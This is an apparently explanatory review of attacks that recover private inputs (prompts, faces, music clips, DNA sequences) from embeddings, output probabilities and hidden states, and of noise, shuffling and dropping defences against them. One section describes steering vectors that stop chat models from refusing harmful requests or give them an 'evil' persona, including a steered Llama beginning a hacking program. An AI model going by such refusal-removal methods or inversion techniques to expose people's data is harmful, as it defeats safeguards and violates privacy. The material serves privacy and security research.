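Many systems store or reveal less than a full layer of hidden states. Search engines, for instance, often keep one embedding per text, a vector that pools the states of all its tokens. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text to recover text from such embeddings. One trained model guesses the text from its embedding. A second compares the guess's embedding with the original embedding and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer, a step that can be repeated many times. The attacker needs to be able to embed new texts but doesn't need the embedding model's weights. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. According to *ctELM* (2026), a 2025 reproduction confirmed the main findings.

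Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for two current commercial models and an older open one. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. These are the percentages recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Type of text | GTR-base (open) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
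|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The gap between these rates and 92% doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer, because GTR-base, one of the models in the original study, has the lowest rate here. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept a single guess at each step, and they note that a longer search might recover more.

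For ordinary prose, they also report scores of 87 to 98 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the tokens of two texts in context. They didn't measure the inverter's score when it was given the wrong embedding, so part of this similarity could come from guessing typical phrases. Health questions often follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may also help explain the high exact-match rate for those questions.

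Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a few leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples or training but must query the embedding model.

Other inverters use a language model's output probabilities. Hu and colleagues extended the injectivity theorem to these probabilities, and some programming interfaces let users obtain them. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that the probabilities reveal the final hidden state almost directly. If h is the normalised final state and wᵢ is the output matrix's row for token i, then

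log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

For example, suppose the hidden state is h = (x, y) and three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in the output matrix. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then x = log p₁ − log p₃ and y = log p₂ − log p₃. In a real model with D numbers per state, D + 1 suitably chosen probabilities determine h up to a fixed linear map, even if the attacker doesn't know the output matrix. The inverter can learn to undo that map.

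Nazir and colleagues collect a model's next-token probabilities while it writes its answer, and train a text-generating model to reconstruct the prompt from them. For Llama 2 Chat, this method recovered the exact prompt in 24.3% of cases with the probabilities from one step and 51.1% with those from 64 steps. An earlier one-step method by Morris and colleagues reached 17.0%, or 23.4% in a version tuned for Llama 2 Chat.

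The gain from more steps illustrates usable information. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the prompt alone determined the whole answer. If the probabilities from the first step already identify the prompt, as the theorem implies, later steps can't add information about it in the strict sense and only make the prompt easier for this inverter to recover.

The exact-match rate varies a lot with the prompts and the model. For Llama 2 Chat, it was 60.5% on requests for code, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method, but only 13.0% on a set of conversations with an AI assistant. For Llama 3 Instruct, it was 32.6% on prompts similar to the training data. Token F1 was much higher in each case (65.7 even on the conversations), so many of the failed reconstructions contained most of the right words.

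If an attacker sees only the text of an answer, the guarantee no longer holds, because many prompts can produce the same words. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for any prompt that would lead to a similar answer, without requiring an exact match to the original prompt. They generate text with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens and train a new model on the result, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given one answer, this model can propose several possible prompts.

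### States that no prompt produces

All these methods assume that the observed state came from a prompt. Steering breaks this assumption, because a steered state almost surely matches no prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove this for random steering vectors and for the commonly used vectors made by subtracting the average state for one set of prompts from the average for another.

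The second proof requires at least two prompts in each set, with some variety in their lengths and tokens. If each set had only one prompt, the vector would be r(x) − r(y), where r(x) and r(y) are the states of the two prompts. Adding it to r(y) would give exactly r(x), the state of a real prompt. Someone could also deliberately choose a vector that produces such a match. Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered sequence then almost surely stops matching at the next position.

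They ran SipIt on three small chat models, steering them with one vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary states, but found no match for steered states at the first position, for any model or prompt. The first state depends only on the first token, so the failure to match any token in the vocabulary there rules out every prompt as the source of those states, within the comparison's tolerance. The result is less impressive if the first position held a start token that all prompts share, because any added vector would then cause a mismatch.

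The researchers next accepted the nearest token at each position, even though it didn't match. This usually returned the original prompt exactly, and stronger steering didn't make other tokens match better. A nearest-neighbour lookup could therefore reach an identifiability rate near 100% on states that no prompt produces. The rate shows that the original tokens are closer than the alternatives, but not that they would reproduce the state.

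A recovered prompt does not always explain a model's behaviour. In one example, a steered Llama model began to write a hacking program that it would normally refuse to write. The reconstruction returned the user's request almost word for word, but the model refused when given that text without steering. Measuring the distance between the observed hidden states and those that the recovered prompt produces would reveal that somebody had altered the states, which the prompt alone would not.

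## Identifying a prompt from a hidden state with added noise

A developer who stores hidden states can add random noise to them to protect the prompts. A noisy state, like a steered one, almost surely matches no prompt exactly, so an attacker must look for the prompt whose state is closest. Bell measures how often this succeeds. The attacker gets one noisy last-token state and a set of candidate prompts that includes the right one. The attacker then computes each candidate's noise-free state and ranks the candidates by their distance from the noisy state. The top-1 rate is the percentage of noisy states for which the right prompt ranks first. It is an identifiability rate with whole prompts as candidates.

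The study covers ten decoder-only models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. Most measurements use a layer about halfway through the model and prompts of 32 or 64 tokens, so they don't show how well retrieval works on long prompts. A first comparison of noise types on Mistral-7B uses a bank of 500 candidates, where chance is 0.2%. Later tests on five of the models use a bank of 50,000, where chance is 0.002%.

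Noise also damages the model's predictions if the model continues from the noisy state. Bell measures this damage as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without noise. At 7 nats, the tokens that the model originally favoured are about e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times less likely (as a geometric average), so the output is useless.

### The rate depends on the distance

These are results for Mistral-7B with 500 candidates, ranked by ordinary straight-line distance. The noise level σ has a different scale for each type of noise, so the damage to predictions is the fairer basis for comparison:

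| Type of noise | σ | Damage to predictions (nats) | Top-1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 1 | 7.12 | 93.6% |
| Equal in all directions | 2 | 8.04 | 19.2% |
| Only outside the 128 most sensitive directions | 1 | 7.11 | 94.8% |
| The same, but weaker in more sensitive directions | 1 | 7.10 | 93.2% |
| Shaped | 5 | 7.05 | 7.0% |
| Shaped | 10 | 8.11 | 0.4% |

Shaped noise affects only 128 of the 4,096 directions. Bell chooses directions in which the states of different prompts lie far apart but small changes do little harm to predictions. At about 7 nats of damage, shaped noise seems to protect prompts 13 times as well as the other types. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because the identification rates for the other types fall sharply just past this point. Another 0.9 nats lowers the rate for equal noise to 19.2%.

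An attacker who knows the shape of the noise can use a better distance. Suppose that states have two coordinates, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The right prompt has the state (0, 0), a wrong one has (9, 2), and the attacker observes (8, 0.1):

| Candidate | Ordinary distance | Distance in units of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right, (0, 0) | √(8² + 0.1²) ≈ 8.0 | √((8/10)² + (0.1/0.1)²) ≈ 1.3 |
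| Wrong, (9, 2) | √(1² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.1 | √((1/10)² + (1.9/0.1)²) ≈ 19.0 |

The ordinary distance favours the wrong prompt because the first coordinate dominates it, even though the noise has made that coordinate almost worthless. The second measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, divides each difference by the amount of noise in that coordinate. For a noisy state y, a candidate state c and noise with covariance matrix Σ, it is

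√((y − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − c)).

With this distance, the top-1 rate for shaped noise on Mistral-7B rose to 100% at every noise level. Shaped noise changes only 128 directions. In the other 3,968, the noisy state still matches the right prompt's state exactly, so the attacker can identify the prompt by ignoring the 128. Σ has no inverse for shaped noise, so Bell adds a small constant to its diagonal. Any noise that leaves some directions unchanged has the same weakness. When noise is equal in all directions, both distances rank the candidates identically.

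Brunner and colleagues could only compare distances by testing them on BERT. Here, if the noise is Gaussian and all candidates are equally likely, ranking them by Mahalanobis distance is known to succeed at least as often on average as any other ranking. The 7% therefore reflects a poor choice of decoder rather than a loss of information about the prompt.

### How much noise retrieval survives

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* guarantees exact recovery only for noise shorter than half the margin, but retrieval often works with much longer noise. A wrong candidate becomes a closer match than the right one only if the noise's component along the line from the right state to the wrong one is more than half the distance between them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, its length is about √4,096 = 64, but its component along any one line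 is usually only about 1.

Bell gives 5.13 as a typical distance between a Mistral-7B state and its closest competitor. The noise vector is 25 times half that distance, but it has only about a 0.5% chance of making such a competitor rank ahead of the correct state. Doubling the noise raises the chance to 10% for each competitor at that distance, which fits the sudden drop in the table.

Distances between states also explain why the same noise affects models so differently. With 50,000 candidates and equal noise at σ = 5, the best attack had a top-1 rate of 0.3% on Mistral-7B, 99.4% on GPT-2 Small and 100% on Phi-2, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B. In GPT-2 Small, the closest competing state is typically about 47 away, so noise of this size rarely moves a state halfway towards it. The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of model. Across eight layers of Mistral-7B, the rate ranged from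 0.1% to 95.5%.

Bell tested 1,536 combinations of noise type, noise level, model and layer. None left the model's most likely next token unchanged in at least half of cases while also holding the best attack's top-1 rate to 50% or less. *Hidden No More* similarly reports an attack that recovers prompts from hidden states almost perfectly and remains effective against noise-based defences.

One noise type, which is stronger in coordinates that matter less for predictions, kept the top-1 rate at or below 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer, but it damaged predictions by about 9 to 16 nats. Bell recommends it because it was the only type to succeed everywhere at σ = 5, but this comparison doesn't hold the damage constant. In GPT-2 Small, equal noise in every coordinate at that level did only 4.8 nats of damage at the middle layer, against at least 9.5 for the recommended type. When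 each type was allowed the same amount of damage, equal noise often gave the lowest retrieval rate on Mistral-7B and the two 14-billion-parameter models.

### Choosing a prompt is easier than writing it out

An attacker needs log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits to pick one of 50,000 candidate prompts, about as many as it takes to specify a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary. Specifying an arbitrary 32-token prompt takes about 500 bits. A high top-1 rate therefore shows that an attacker can use the state to distinguish the prompts in the bank, which are mostly unrelated passages, but not that they could reconstruct a prompt outside it.

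Bell also trained a network to reconstruct 32-token prompts from a single GPT-2 Small state. Even without noise, the network never got a whole prompt right and recovered only 7.8% of the tokens, while retrieval at the same layer succeeded 99.4% of the time with noise at σ = 5. A version given the states at all 32 positions recovered 94.0% of prompts exactly without noise and 22.6% with equal noise at σ = 5. The other results, which use only one state per prompt, therefore greatly understate how easily prompts could be recovered from a system that stores every position.

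Shaped noise was slightly more effective than equal noise against the single-state networks, the best of which recovered 1.7% of tokens under shaped noise and 2.2% under equal noise. The low score under shaped noise probably reflects the network's training, because the network begins with a linear map that could discard the 128 noisy directions. Bell instead calls noise in only some directions a fundamental obstacle to trained inverters.

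### Removing the most sensitive directions

To find out which parts of a state matter for prediction, Bell computed the gradient of the prediction error for many prompts. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the state would increase the error fastest. The 128 directions that capture most of these gradients are the "sensitive" ones. In one test the model continued from a state without its component in these directions, and in the other from that component alone. These are the median changes in the predictions, in nats:

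| Model | Removing the 128 directions | Keeping only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 6.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.01 | 4.26 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.013 | 3.77 |
| Phi-2 | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.058 | 8.85 |

In the six newer models, removing the sensitive directions hardly changes the output, while keeping only those directions ruins it. In the GPT-2 models, both operations seriously damage the output, removal more so.

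Part of this contrast arises because 128 directions are 3% of the total in Mistral-7B but 17% in GPT-2 Small, so keeping only those directions discards 97% of the state's dimensions in Mistral-7B. When only 32 directions (4%) are used in GPT-2 Small, removing them has a smaller effect than keeping only them (2.28 nats against 5.18), as in the newer models. But the proportion can't explain all of the contrast. The 128 directions are 8% of the total in GPT-2 XL and 6% in TinyLlama, yet the effect of removing them is 7.01 nats in GPT-2 XL and 0.006 in TinyLlama. Bell suspects differences in architecture and length of training, but didn't test them separately.

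Removing the directions to which a model's predictions are most sensitive can change those predictions very little if the hidden states barely vary along them. Suppose a model's output is 100a + b, where a varies between −0.001 and 0.001 and b between −5 and 5. The output is a hundred times as sensitive to a as to b, but setting a to zero changes it by at most 0.1, because nearly all the variation comes from b.

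An experiment on Mistral-7B supports this interpretation. Bell took 25 pairs of unrelated prompts and replaced part of the first prompt's hidden state with the same part of the second's. Replacing the 128 sensitive directions left the most likely next token unchanged in 96% of cases. Replacing everything else moved the predictions most of the way to those of the second prompt, leaving a difference of 0.59 nats. The model's predictions therefore depend mainly on the directions outside the sensitive 128.

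### The directions barely carry over to new prompts

For the three largest models, Bell estimated the sensitive directions from only 200 prompts. These directions capture over 99% of the gradients' squared length on those prompts, but 5% to 7% on another 200. Random directions would capture 3.1% in Mistral-7B and 2.5% in the two larger models, so the estimated directions capture only about twice as much as random ones on new prompts.

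The noise experiments support this. Weak noise in all directions of Mistral-7B's hidden state changed its predictions by 0.119 nats, and leaving the 128 sensitive directions free of noise reduced this only to 0.114. If those directions accounted for 99% of the sensitivity, the change should have almost disappeared. The removal test may therefore show little more about the largest models than that they tolerate losing 128 fairly arbitrary directions. The estimates for the smaller models used 2,000 prompts and should be better, but Bell recommends using many more prompts than the state has dimensions, and TinyLlama's states have 2,048 dimensions.

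In GPT-2 Small, the 640 directions that remain after the 128 sensitive ones are removed preserve 92.0% of the typical distance to the closest competitor. A random set of 640 directions would preserve about √(640/768) = 91.3%, so the information that identifies the prompt seems to be spread fairly evenly across the state's directions. The 128 sensitive directions alone preserve 39.4%, and 128 random directions preserve 40.8%. Bell infers from this last figure that the remaining directions are specifically aligned with the differences between prompts, but that compares 640 directions with a random set of only 128.

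Mistral-7B uses the directions outside the sensitive 128, and those directions also identify the prompt. So these results don't divide a hidden state into a part that the model uses and a part that only identifies the prompt. A high top-1 rate, like a successful probe, doesn't show whether the model uses the information that made the identification possible.

Bell also tried to build such a division into a model, a "split-memory transformer" with about 90 million parameters. Each state has a narrow part of 64 or 128 numbers, which the model uses to make predictions, and a wide part that influences the narrow one only weakly. The 128 most sensitive directions account for over 99% of the sensitivity, compared with about 22% in an ordinary model trained on the same data. Bell reports that this design combines moderate privacy with moderately intact predictions, which none of the 1,536 tests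 did. But its predictions are much worse even without added noise. Its average next-token loss is between 5.80 and 6.08 nats, compared with 4.23 in the ordinary model, which makes the correct next token about five to six times less likely.

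## Recovering inputs that are not text

SipIt can recover a prompt because there is a limited list of tokens to try at each position, and only one of them reproduces the observed state. An image patch has far too many possible versions to test this way. We also can't confirm patches one at a time, because the first patch's state already depends on the whole image. Exact match is not a useful score for images either, because making one pixel slightly brighter produces a different image that looks the same to a person.

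The injectivity theorem covers finite sets of prompts, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* leaves vision and music transformers as an open problem. If pixel values are real numbers, some vision transformers must give different images the same hidden states. ViT-B/32 multiplies the 3,072 values of a patch by a matrix to get an embedding of 768 numbers. The values can therefore change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the embedding, and such changes don't affect any later layer. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, which makes the set of images finite, and in exact arithmetic almost every matrix would give different patches different embeddings. But there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible patches of this size, and 768 numbers of 16 bits can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values, so some patches must share an embedding once it is rounded to 16-bit numbers.

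*QuoVLA* (2026) studies models that act on camera images and written instructions. It extends the theorem to these models by assuming that the set of inputs is finite and that converting images to tokens never gives two different inputs the same result. The second assumption covers much of what a proof for images would have to establish.

### What counts as the same image

Inverting the features of image networks goes back to 2015, when Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi adjusted an input image until its features matched a given set. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (Glytsos and McFee, 2026) recounts that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox instead trained a decoder to produce the image from its features. Both methods return an approximate copy, so researchers have to decide how closely it must match the original to count as recovered.

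The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where 255 is the largest pixel value. A higher PSNR means a better copy, and a tenfold increase in MSE lowers it by 10 dB. Take a strip of four grey pixels and two attempts to reconstruct it:

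| Strip | Pixel values | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 110, 100, 110 | – | – | – |
| Slightly brighter copy | 110, 120, 110, 120 | 100 | 28.1 dB | 0.996 |
| Copy with the pattern reversed | 110, 100, 110, 100 | 100 | 28.1 dB | 0.08 |

Every pixel is off by 10 in both copies, so PSNR can't distinguish them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) can, because it compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of small regions:

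SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2·cov + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)).

Here μ and μ′ are the two regions' averages, σ² and σ′² their variances, and cov their covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ (usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images) keep the ratio stable in dark or flat regions. Identical images score 1.

A third kind of score, the perceptual distance LPIPS, runs both images through a trained network and compares the hidden states. Lower is better. In *RTLViT* (2026), which reconstructs photographs taken without a lens, every component that the researchers removed lowered PSNR and SSIM and raised LPIPS, so the three scores can agree. They still define "the same image" differently, as do two scores that start from the finished reconstruction:

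| Score | Two images count as the same if |
|---|---|
| MSE and PSNR | corresponding pixels have nearly the same values |
| SSIM | small regions have similar brightness, contrast and patterns |
| LPIPS | another network gives them similar hidden states |
| Re-identification | the reconstruction is closer to its original than to any other image in a set |
| Label agreement | a classifier gives both the same label |

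Only re-identification has a chance level that can be calculated from a set of candidates. The other measures need a baseline guess made without the hidden state for comparison.

### Putting shuffled patches back in order

Some systems run the first layers of a vision transformer on a phone and send the hidden states of the image patches to a server, which runs the rest. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) tested whether an attacker on the server could reconstruct the image, and whether shuffling or dropping patches would prevent it. The paper used two models with 12 blocks and 196 patches per image: ViT-B/16, which learned to classify images, and MAE-B/16, which first learned to fill in masked patches. The attacker trained on a quarter of ImageNet's training images and was tested on the full validation set.

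An ordinary decoder, which relies on the patches being in their original order, reached an average SSIM of 0.700 on ViT-B/16, but only 0.246 after shuffling. Shuffling leaves the individual states unchanged, so Leggio and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each patch's original position from them. This is an identifiability test with position as the target. There are 196 possible positions, so chance accuracy is 0.5%. A linear classifier was almost perfect in the early layers but much worse in the deep ones. A small transformer that processes all the patches together remained accurate in every layer.

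The attacker can use the predicted positions to reorder the patches, then apply the ordinary decoder. For both models, the resulting reconstructions were about as good at several depths as those made without shuffling. The SSIM of 0.246 was therefore due to a mismatch between the decoder and its input, not a loss of information.

The small transformer may read each patch's position from its individual state, or it may infer positions from the picture's content, for example by placing sky above grass and joining the two halves of a face. Leggio and colleagues propose a defence that helps separate these explanations. They remove the position embeddings from the part of the model that runs on the phone, then retrain that part's blocks so that the unchanged server still gives the original predictions. Without position embeddings, a transformer treats its patches as an unordered set, so any position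 the attacker recovers must come from the picture's content.

For ViT-B/16, this defence combined with shuffling kept the SSIM below 0.4. For MAE-B/16, the SSIM rose from 0.384 when the phone ran two blocks to 0.501 when it ran eight. Leggio and colleagues attribute the rise to MAE's training, which rewards preserving spatial relationships. The retraining may also contribute. The server's blocks rely on position information in the states they receive, so the phone's blocks can reproduce the original predictions better if they infer the layout and add it back to the states. With more blocks they can do this better, and the model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 72.0% over the same range.

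Training the phone's blocks to mislead a position classifier reduced the SSIM for MAE-B/16 at block 8 to 0.377 and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The same training lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 81.3% to 68.4%.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that most of this spatial structure comes from the first block's MLP in a ViT-B with learned position embeddings. Copying that MLP's output from a normal run into a run with permuted patches restored 80% to 83% of the structure lost in the final block. In a model with rotary embeddings, the structure builds up in the attention layers of several blocks, so a defence would have to change more than the input.

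Dropping patches protects the image better than shuffling them, but it makes the classifier less accurate. Leggio and colleagues chose the number to drop using a score weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for privacy. At the chosen settings, the server received the states of only 36 to 66 of MAE-B/16's 196 patches, yet the reconstructions still had an SSIM above 0.5 at every depth. This is possible because attention has already mixed information about the dropped patches into the remaining states, and because the attacker's network has learned what photographs usually look like.

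SSIM gives credit for both recovering the missing area and guessing it, so it can't separate the two. Merging 20 patches per block comes close to a control for guessing, because it left ViT-B/16 with only the class token after block 10, and the attack doesn't use that token. Any similarity the attack achieves there comes from prior information about what typical photographs look like.

### Rebuilding photographs from a language model's layers

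In *Inverting the Hidden*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered both the image and the accompanying text given to two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used hidden states from about two-thirds of the way through the language model's layers. Their attack uses trained networks to make a first reconstruction, then runs it through the model and adjusts it to bring its hidden states closer to the observed ones.

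| Qwen3-VL-8B | First layer tested | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text: tokens recovered | 100% | 91.4% |
| Faces: PSNR | 21.7 dB | 17.7 dB |

For text, 100% recovery means that the attacker has the original, but the PSNR scale has no such point. At the main test layer, the average MSE for faces was 0.0133 with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a typical error of about 29 levels out of 255, which leaves the face blurred but recognisable.

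A uniform mid-grey image gives a useful baseline for PSNR. Its pixels are never off by more than half the range, so its MSE is at most 0.25 and its PSNR at least 6.0 dB. One of the earlier attacks in the comparison had an MSE of 0.2504 on faces, which is worse than the grey image would have scored. A more informative comparison is with the strongest earlier attack, which reached 15.6 dB, against 19.2 dB for the new one.

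Jin and colleagues also ran a classifier on the reconstructed faces to check ten attributes, such as glasses, hair colour and smiling. It was 84.4% to 89.5% accurate across layers and models, compared with 94.2% on the original photographs. Here too the chance level is well above 50%. Only one of 192 sampled faces had a moustache, so always answering "no moustache" would be right for more than 99% of them.

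Matching the hidden states is much weaker confirmation for images than for text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 100 adjustment steps reduced the mismatch between states by 61% but improved the PSNR of the image's edges by only 0.17 dB. Jin and colleagues suggest that many images with different fine detail produce almost the same states. Their settings also limited the gain, because they capped the root-mean-square change to the image at 1% of the brightness range. The remaining error was about 11.5%, so even a perfect adjustment would have added only about 0.8 dB of ordinary PSNR.

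Even when we can't recover the exact image from the state, the state may still identify the features we care about. Jin and colleagues divide the ways an image can vary into features of interest, such as a smile, and nuisances, such as brightness. They prove that, among images similar to a given one, the state identifies the features if no change in the nuisances can have the same effect on the state as a change in the features. For example, if s measures the smile, b measures the brightness, and the state is (s + b, b), then subtracting the second number from the first gives s. If the state were (s + b, s + b), brightening the photograph would change the state in the same way as broadening the smile.

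Their margin measures how much of the state's response to the features the nuisances can't reproduce. It is about 0.71 in the first example and 0 in the second. All 2,800 margins they estimated in the two models were positive. This is weak evidence, for the same reason as the search for collisions between prompts. The tests used 9 or 16 feature directions and 16 nuisance directions, and so few directions are almost always independent in a space with thousands of dimensions. The estimates also started from the image tokens that enter the language model, so they don't measure what the image encoder had already lost.

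### Music and the cost of averaging

Glytsos and McFee measured how much detail music loses when an encoder averages many states into one vector or a few. They retrained the same audio generator on several kinds of embedding, reconstructed five-second clips without vocals, and checked whether each reconstruction was closest to its own source among 26,367 clips. They also compared the ten most fitting descriptive tags of each reconstruction and its source. The encoders are not all transformers, but two of them appear in two versions that differ only in how much they average:

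| Embedding | Numbers per clip | Source ranked first | Tags shared with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish (trained to classify sounds) | About 800 | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP (trained to match sounds with text), one vector | 512 | 0.6% | 75% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt (trained to classify sounds), averaged over frequencies | About 12,500 | 9.4% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged over frequencies | About 88,000 | 35.2% | 81% |
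| EnCodec (trained to reproduce audio) | 96,000 | 89.4% | 85% |

Less averaging makes re-identification about four times as likely in both CLAP and ConvNeXt. The larger ConvNeXt embedding has nearly as many numbers as EnCodec's but a much lower re-identification rate, so size isn't the only factor. Training to classify sounds doesn't require an encoder to keep every detail, which may explain the gap, but EnCodec's architecture also differs.

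Only 0.4% of the VGGish reconstructions can be matched to their source clip, though that is about a hundred times the 0.004% expected by chance. The tags suggest a close match, but Glytsos and McFee give no figure for unrelated clips, which might also share many tags.

As with Bell's prompts, picking the right clip from a list should be easier than reconstructing it. Someone who has all 26,367 clips and the encoder could embed each one and look for an exact match.

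Embeddings like these can also retain labels. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested whether CLAP and three other audio representations reveal a speaker's identity and gender, and concluded that such representations don't protect privacy by themselves.

### DNA, with four letters and one vector

Exact match is a sensible measure for DNA, unlike for images, because DNA's alphabet has only four letters. For short sequences, an attacker could even list every possibility. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested three models in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*. DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) are transformers, while Evo 2 also uses convolutions, which combine nearby positions with fixed weights. They averaged the states at all positions in each sequence into one vector, then trained a decoder to recover the letters from it.

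Averaging the states would lose the order of the letters if each state represented only its own letter. "ACGT" and "TGCA" would then have the same average, and the roughly one billion 15-letter sequences would share 816 averages, one for each combination of letter counts. The average can preserve order only if the states also contain information about position or neighbouring letters.

Kreuer and colleagues first looked for collisions among 2,000 sequences of each length, or about two million pairs per length, and found none. At length 10, all 1,048,576 sequences form about 550 billion pairs, so the sample covers very few of them even there. Checking all of them would have required only about a million runs of each model.

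They then tested the decoders on 50,000 new sequences of each length from the human reference genome. The main score is Levenshtein similarity. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. Each cell gives this similarity, followed by the percentage of sequences recovered exactly:

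| Letters | Possible sequences | DNABERT-2 | Evo 2 | NTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 million | 0.558 / 5.5% | 0.669 / 0.6% | 0.983 / 88.0% |
| 15 | 1.1 billion | 0.536 / 1.5% | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.982 / 82.6% |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.528 / 0.2% | 0.997 / 96.2% | 0.979 / 71.1% |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.520 / 0.1% | 0.929 / 31.8% | 0.875 / 17.5% |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 0.508 / 0.0% | 0.665 / 1.6% | 0.675 / 4.2% |

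The chance level for Levenshtein similarity is higher than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four equally common letters. Random sequences with realistic letter frequencies scored 34% to 44%, depending on length, because insertions and deletions can line up matching letters at different positions. For example, "ACGT" and "CGTA" don't match at any position, but deleting the first A and adding one at the end turns one into the other, so their similarity is 50%.

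For 100-letter sequences, DNABERT-2's similarity of 0.508 is above the random baseline, but only 25.2% of the letters are correct at their own positions, about what guessing would give. The position-by-position score is strict because one missing letter shifts all the later ones. Even so, the decoder may have learned little more than what human DNA tends to look like. Giving it the vector of a different sequence would show how much of the 0.508 comes from that alone.

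A sequence of 100 DNA letters takes only 200 bits, so limited room in the vectors can't explain why the scores fall with length. The decoders for Evo 2 and NTv2 were still improving when training stopped. In a smaller experiment with 25 letters, the similarity for DNABERT-2 was 0.496 using vectors from its last layer and 0.718 using those from its third, so its apparent resistance to reconstruction depends partly on the layer.

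Evo 2's poor result at 10 letters also reflects the decoder's limits more than a lack of information in the vector. Kreuer and colleagues suspect that the edges of such short sequences disturb Evo 2's convolutions. But an attacker with access to the model could embed every 10-letter sequence and look up the observed vector, which would identify the sequence unless another one produces the same vector.

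High similarity doesn't always reveal anything personal, because people's genomes are nearly identical. Of 15,000 stretches of 25 letters from real individuals, 14,647 matched the reference genome exactly. The researchers therefore separately tested 338 stretches that contained a personal variant and didn't occur in the decoders' training data. The decoders recovered 96.4% of these exactly from Evo 2's vectors, 73.4% from NTv2's and none from DNABERT-2's. The first two rates are about the same as for ordinary sequences, so those decoders weren't just reproducing the reference genome.

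Kreuer and colleagues also tried to identify a person among 1,000 candidates by adding up the similarities over many 25-letter stretches. When they chose stretches with common variants and the attacker knew their location in the genome, 32 stretches were enough for 99% accuracy with Evo 2 and NTv2, and 256 were enough with DNABERT-2. The DNABERT-2 decoder recovered almost no stretch exactly, but a slight advantage for the right candidate at each location adds up. If the attacker had to find the locations by comparing the reconstructions with the reference genome, 64 stretches were enough with Evo 2 and 128 with NTv2, while accuracy with DNABERT-2 stayed close to the chance level of 0.1%.
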